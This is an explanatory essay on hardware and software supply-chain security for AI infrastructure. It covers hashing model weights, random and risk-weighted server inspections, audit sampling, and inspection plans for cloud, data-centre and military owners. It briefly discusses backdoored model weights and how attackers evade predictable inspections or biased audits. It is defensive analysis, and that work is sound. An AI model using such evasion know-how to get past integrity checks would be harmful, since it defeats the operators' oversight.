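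Software can also be checked immediately before it runs. A computer can load a program into memory, hash it and run it only if the hash matches, which leaves an intruder almost no time to change it in between. A factory checks hardware before shipping it, but many people handle it afterward. Huang, in *Supply Chain Security Talk*, compares this to checking a program thoroughly, sending it unencrypted over the internet and trusting whatever arrives. An attacker can still change a model's weights in a GPU's memory after they are hashed, but the operator can close most of this gap by hashing them again.

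Staff can also copy a file to a machine the intruder has never touched and examine it there, which they can't do with a chip's circuits. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a hobbyist who bought a $30 Android TV streaming box of a kind named in official warnings. The hobbyist never connected it to the internet, and copied its storage through test points on the board. The copy contained factory-installed malware that hooked into every app as it started. Copying still depends on some hardware, because a storage device's own firmware could in principle return clean data in place of the altered data.

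Finally, a bad file is quick to replace. In November 2026 an attacker put fake updates into the storage that cPGuard, a security program for web servers, uses to distribute its updates. According to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026), about 2,950 customer servers installed them in a little over 70 minutes. The vendor then released clean updates that removed the attacker's hidden access without anyone having to visit a server. The owners still had to replace the stolen keys and password hashes separately.

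An update cannot remove an altered chip, so someone has to order, inspect and install a replacement. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) similarly notes that flaws in the hardware behind attestation are extremely hard to fix after manufacture. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the largest AI clusters have almost no spare capacity, so widespread failures can leave the whole cluster idle.

The speed of software also helps attackers. Someone who needed an hour to fit each hardware implant would have to work full time for about a year and a half to alter as many servers as the cPGuard attacker reached. Changing a chip's layout or a board's design avoids this delay because the change reaches every unit the factory makes.

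### Opening servers at random

Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 servers and somebody has fitted implants in ten of them. Each server can hash its own files at the same time as the others, so checking the whole fleet's software takes about as long as checking one machine. To find the implants, staff have to open servers. If k of the n servers have an implant and staff open m at random, the chance of reaching at least one is

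1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use this formula for audits. In a large fleet the result is very close to 1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ. Each altered server has a chance of 1 − m/n of staying closed, and the search fails only if all k do. For a 95% chance of success with ten altered servers, (1 − m/n)¹⁰ has to fall to 0.05. That makes m/n about 0.26, so staff must open about 2,600 servers.

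If an inspection notices only half of the implants in the servers it covers, staff have to open twice as many.

| Altered servers among 10,000 | Servers to open if inspection notices every implant | Servers to open if it notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 590 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Not achievable: opening all 10,000 gives a 50% chance |

At an hour per server, 2,600 inspections would take one person about 16 months, and 9,500 would take nearly five years.

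Nobody knows whether half is a fair guess. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) reviewed attacks on circuit boards in *SoK*. They found few studies that measured how much a realistic implant disturbs a board, and they knew of no comprehensive study of how much untampered boards vary. Researchers usually report which of their own test implants they caught, and most teams use different implants, so their methods are hard to compare.

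Improving inspections can help more than doing more of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and finds 80% of the faults in them, so a given fault has a 32% chance of being found in one year and a 69% chance over three. It recommends raising the detection rate or choosing the controls better before hiring more auditors. Likewise, if the cloud provider had photographs good enough to show every implant instead of half of them, it would need 2,600 fewer inspections.

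### Servers that an attacker has chosen

Sampling works well against cheating that has to be widespread. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers how inspectors could enforce rules on training large AI models. A forbidden training run would need many chips, and inspectors would need to catch only one. With ten million chips in the world, about 232 inspectors who each checked 1,000 chips a year would have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end.

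An attacker who wants one customer's data may need to alter only one server. If the provider opened 2,600 servers at random, it would have a 26% chance of opening the altered one. The attacker also has good reason not to alter more, because each extra implant makes detection more likely.

The provider can find an altered server with fewer inspections if it knows which servers are most at risk. Suppose one of 10,000 servers has been altered, and there is an 80% chance that it is among the 500 that engineers opened last year. Inspecting those 500 gives an 80% chance of reaching it, compared with 5% for a random 500. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) shows that inspecting in order from highest to lowest risk takes the fewest inspections on average, provided the inspector has a full list and never misses an alteration.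 In this example the average is about 1,250, compared with 5,000 in random order. A 95% chance of success would still take about 7,600 inspections, because the remaining 20% of the risk is spread over the other 9,500 servers.

An inspector without a list may encounter the same machines repeatedly, for example at a depot that robots pass through. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) shows that choosing in proportion to risk is then no more efficient than choosing uniformly at random, because the inspector keeps rechecking the same high-risk items. The best strategy is to choose in proportion to the square root of the risk. In the server example, a recently opened server is 76 times as likely as any other to be the altered one, but an inspector without a list should pick it only about nine times as often.

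These results assume that the risk estimates are right and that the attacker cannot exploit them. In 1999 US airports began using a computer system that picked passengers for extra screening by profile. *Carnival Booth* argues that this was less secure than random searches, because a terrorist cell could find out by trial which of its members the system did not select. Similarly, a dishonest engineer who noticed that inspectors opened every repaired server might alter one that had no work order. Selecting by risk works better than random selection when the attacker can't easily switch to a low-risk server, for example because locks and cameras make an unauthorised visit dangerous. Some random inspections are still worth keeping in case the attacker can switch.

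Those inspections have to be hard to predict. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, explain that adding a check for 30% of visitors gives about 30% of the benefit of checking everyone if people can't avoid it, but very little if they can. If guards search every tenth visitor, three people working together can avoid the search by counting. If the provider opened 10% of its servers each year, drawn at random from the whole fleet each time, about 35% would still be unopened after ten years. Shuffling the list once and working through it in secret order would reach them all, and a few surprise repeat visits would stop an engineer from assuming that an inspected server won't be opened again.

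### Where the rule fails

Comparing hashes does not reveal malicious software that was already present when the reference hash was computed. SolarWinds signed its compromised release, and the malware on the TV box had a valid signature as a system application. The hobbyist noticed apps that made no sense on such a device, which a hash comparison would not have shown.

Backdoored weights are even harder to detect, because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads a suspicious program. Much like a chip buyer, a company that downloads an unfamiliar model has imperfect tests and no copy it knows to be clean.

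Firmware falls between software and hardware. Zhao and Lie, in *Is Hardware More Secure than Software?*, question the belief that hardware is safer and point out how much of it now depends on firmware. Anyone who can read firmware can hash it like any other file, but it runs beneath the programs that would do the checking. Huang found that every modern computer must run several closed-source pieces of firmware before the owner's first instruction. Eclypsium's researchers altered a model's weights through firmware, and Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that compromising any one hardware component could be enough to do so.

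Some altered hardware is easier to find than altered software. Anyone who opened an altered Ledger wallet could see the extra circuit board, even though the wallet had passed its software check. Huang designed Betrusted, a secure messaging device, to be easy to inspect. Its owner can check the keyboard's switches and wires by holding the keyboard up to the light, and can see every transistor in the screen's glass with a USB microscope. The processor is built on an FPGA with its circuits placed at random, so an attacker who altered a few cells at the factory could not know what those cells would do.

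Good design can also make many implants useless, even if nobody finds them. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that proper cryptographic design and careful implementation would prevent most of them. If two chips encrypt and authenticate their messages, an implant on the wire between them cannot read the messages or alter them unnoticed. The attacker then has to tamper with a chip, where the features are between a hundred and a million times smaller than on a board. Cryptography can't protect parts too simple to use it, such as buttons and power regulators. Its protection also depends on the details of the cryptographic design, as the forged attestation reports showed for server memory.

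The most serious exception is that every software check runs on hardware, so if a server's hardware has been altered, a clean result from it is not evidence that the software is intact. Hashing a copy of the software on a second machine mostly solves this problem, because the attacker would have to control that machine too. Altered software is therefore easy to detect only if the owner has at least one machine they have good reason to trust.

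### Whether hardware attacks are rare

One argument for spending almost everything on software checks is that hardware attacks are rare because they need access, money and time. Those requirements vary widely. Huang's talk covers attacks that take a penny and a few seconds as well as some that take months and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) repeats his estimates of tens of thousands of dollars for an added chip wired inside an existing part's casing and several hundred thousand for one in a chip-sized package. Margin Research thinks cheap counterfeit and recycled parts are the most likely hardware problem, and that they usually aren't a security issue.

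Microsoft relied on this reasoning when it designed the Xbox One games console. According to Harrison and colleagues, it did not worry about tampering inside chips because such an attack costs more than several video games. The weights of a leading AI model are worth far more than several video games, so their owner should take less comfort from the cost of an attack.

The cost of hardware attacks is better evidence that they are rare than the small number of known cases, because these attacks are hard to find. *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (Schneier, 2019) compares finding them to looking for a needle in a haystack without knowing what a needle looks like. Cisco searched its routers for spy chips and found none because it did not know what the NSA's devices might look like, according to a report quoted by DSHR's Blog (2018). Most owners of altered Ledger wallets learned of the implants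 only from the thefts. An implant that quietly copied a model's weights would give no such warning.

Suppose the cloud provider opens 1,000 of its 10,000 servers at random and finds no implants. If each inspection has a 50% chance of detecting an implant that is present, the provider can be 95% confident that no more than about 60 of its servers have one. That is weak assurance for a year of searching, and it does not cover kinds of implants that the inspections cannot detect.

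The cost of a hardware implant is still a good reason for most owners to check software first, unless an attacker would gain more from a particular machine than the implant costs.

### How three owners might divide their effort

A firm that rents GPUs in the cloud can't open them, so nearly all its own effort should go into software. It can hash its weights and settings at every load, require attestation from both the processor and the GPU, and recompute some answers on another provider's machines. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for spot-checking fine-tuning, which divides the provider's computation into blocks and lets the customer verify a random few. If the provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, verifying ten catches it about 65% of the time. A single altered block would usually go undetected, so customers worried about poisoned training data should instead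 verify the input block of every training step.

For hardware, the firm depends on the provider's own inspections, and a provider that chooses which records to show can leave out the bad ones. Karamuk and colleagues propose that the holder of the records first register a hash of each one with several independent servers. An unpredictable public random number then determines which records the holder must reveal. The rules also have to prevent the holder from secretly repeating the draw. If ten of 1,000 records are bad and the sample is 10%, one draw misses all ten about 35% of the time, but a provider that could make five draws and publish the best would escape detection 88% of the time. The scheme therefore allows only one registration under each agreed name, though it cannot show that the provider listed every server it owns.

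A data-centre operator with 10,000 servers should run the software checks automatically on all of them and spend most of its inspectors' time on hardware. With 1,000 inspection hours a year, it could spend 500 on servers that engineers have opened, 400 on a random sample of the others, and 100 on the few machines that hold the signing keys, reference values and checking programs. The last 100 hours are probably the most valuable, because tampering with the verifier could let every altered server in the building pass. The random inspections have only about a 4% chance of reaching any one altered server, so they are mainly useful for finding changes that affect a whole batch and deterring staff from tampering.

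The operator should give little warning before inspecting hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends randomly timed inspections at short notice, to prevent cover-ups. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that US officials check for smuggling by recalling exported chips at random by serial number and lending the owner replacements from a reserve. The operator could limit disruption in the same way, by swapping in spare trays and inspecting the recalled ones at a bench.

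A military user of robots should devote much more of its effort to hardware, perhaps half. Its opponents may be states that can afford the expensive attacks, and its machines often leave its control. *Critical Infrastructure Security Goes to Space* (2023) points out that an attacker can intercept a module after its owner has verified it, alter it and send it on. It recommends at least tamper detection for any system that will be out of its operator's hands. The robots' size makes it practical to inspect every one instead of a sample. At 20 minutes each, one technician could inspect all 400 robots in a unit in about 133 hours. If a robot has been missing, the unit can replace its computer with one from guarded stock and send the old one to a laboratory.

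Inspecting hardware would not be enough against a capable state. In September 2024, explosives hidden in pagers and walkie-talkies used by members of Hezbollah detonated across Lebanon. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (2025) notes that X-rays, CT scans and explosives detectors all have limits against sophisticated tampering. Careful purchasing matters as well. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company, asked for quotes on military chips with made-up part numbers, and received 40 offers. Buying spare computers by several routes, under names that do not identify the armed force, makes it harder for an enemy to know which ones to alter. The force should still hash the model every time a robot starts, because an enemy who has a captured robot for an hour can change a file much more easily than a chip.
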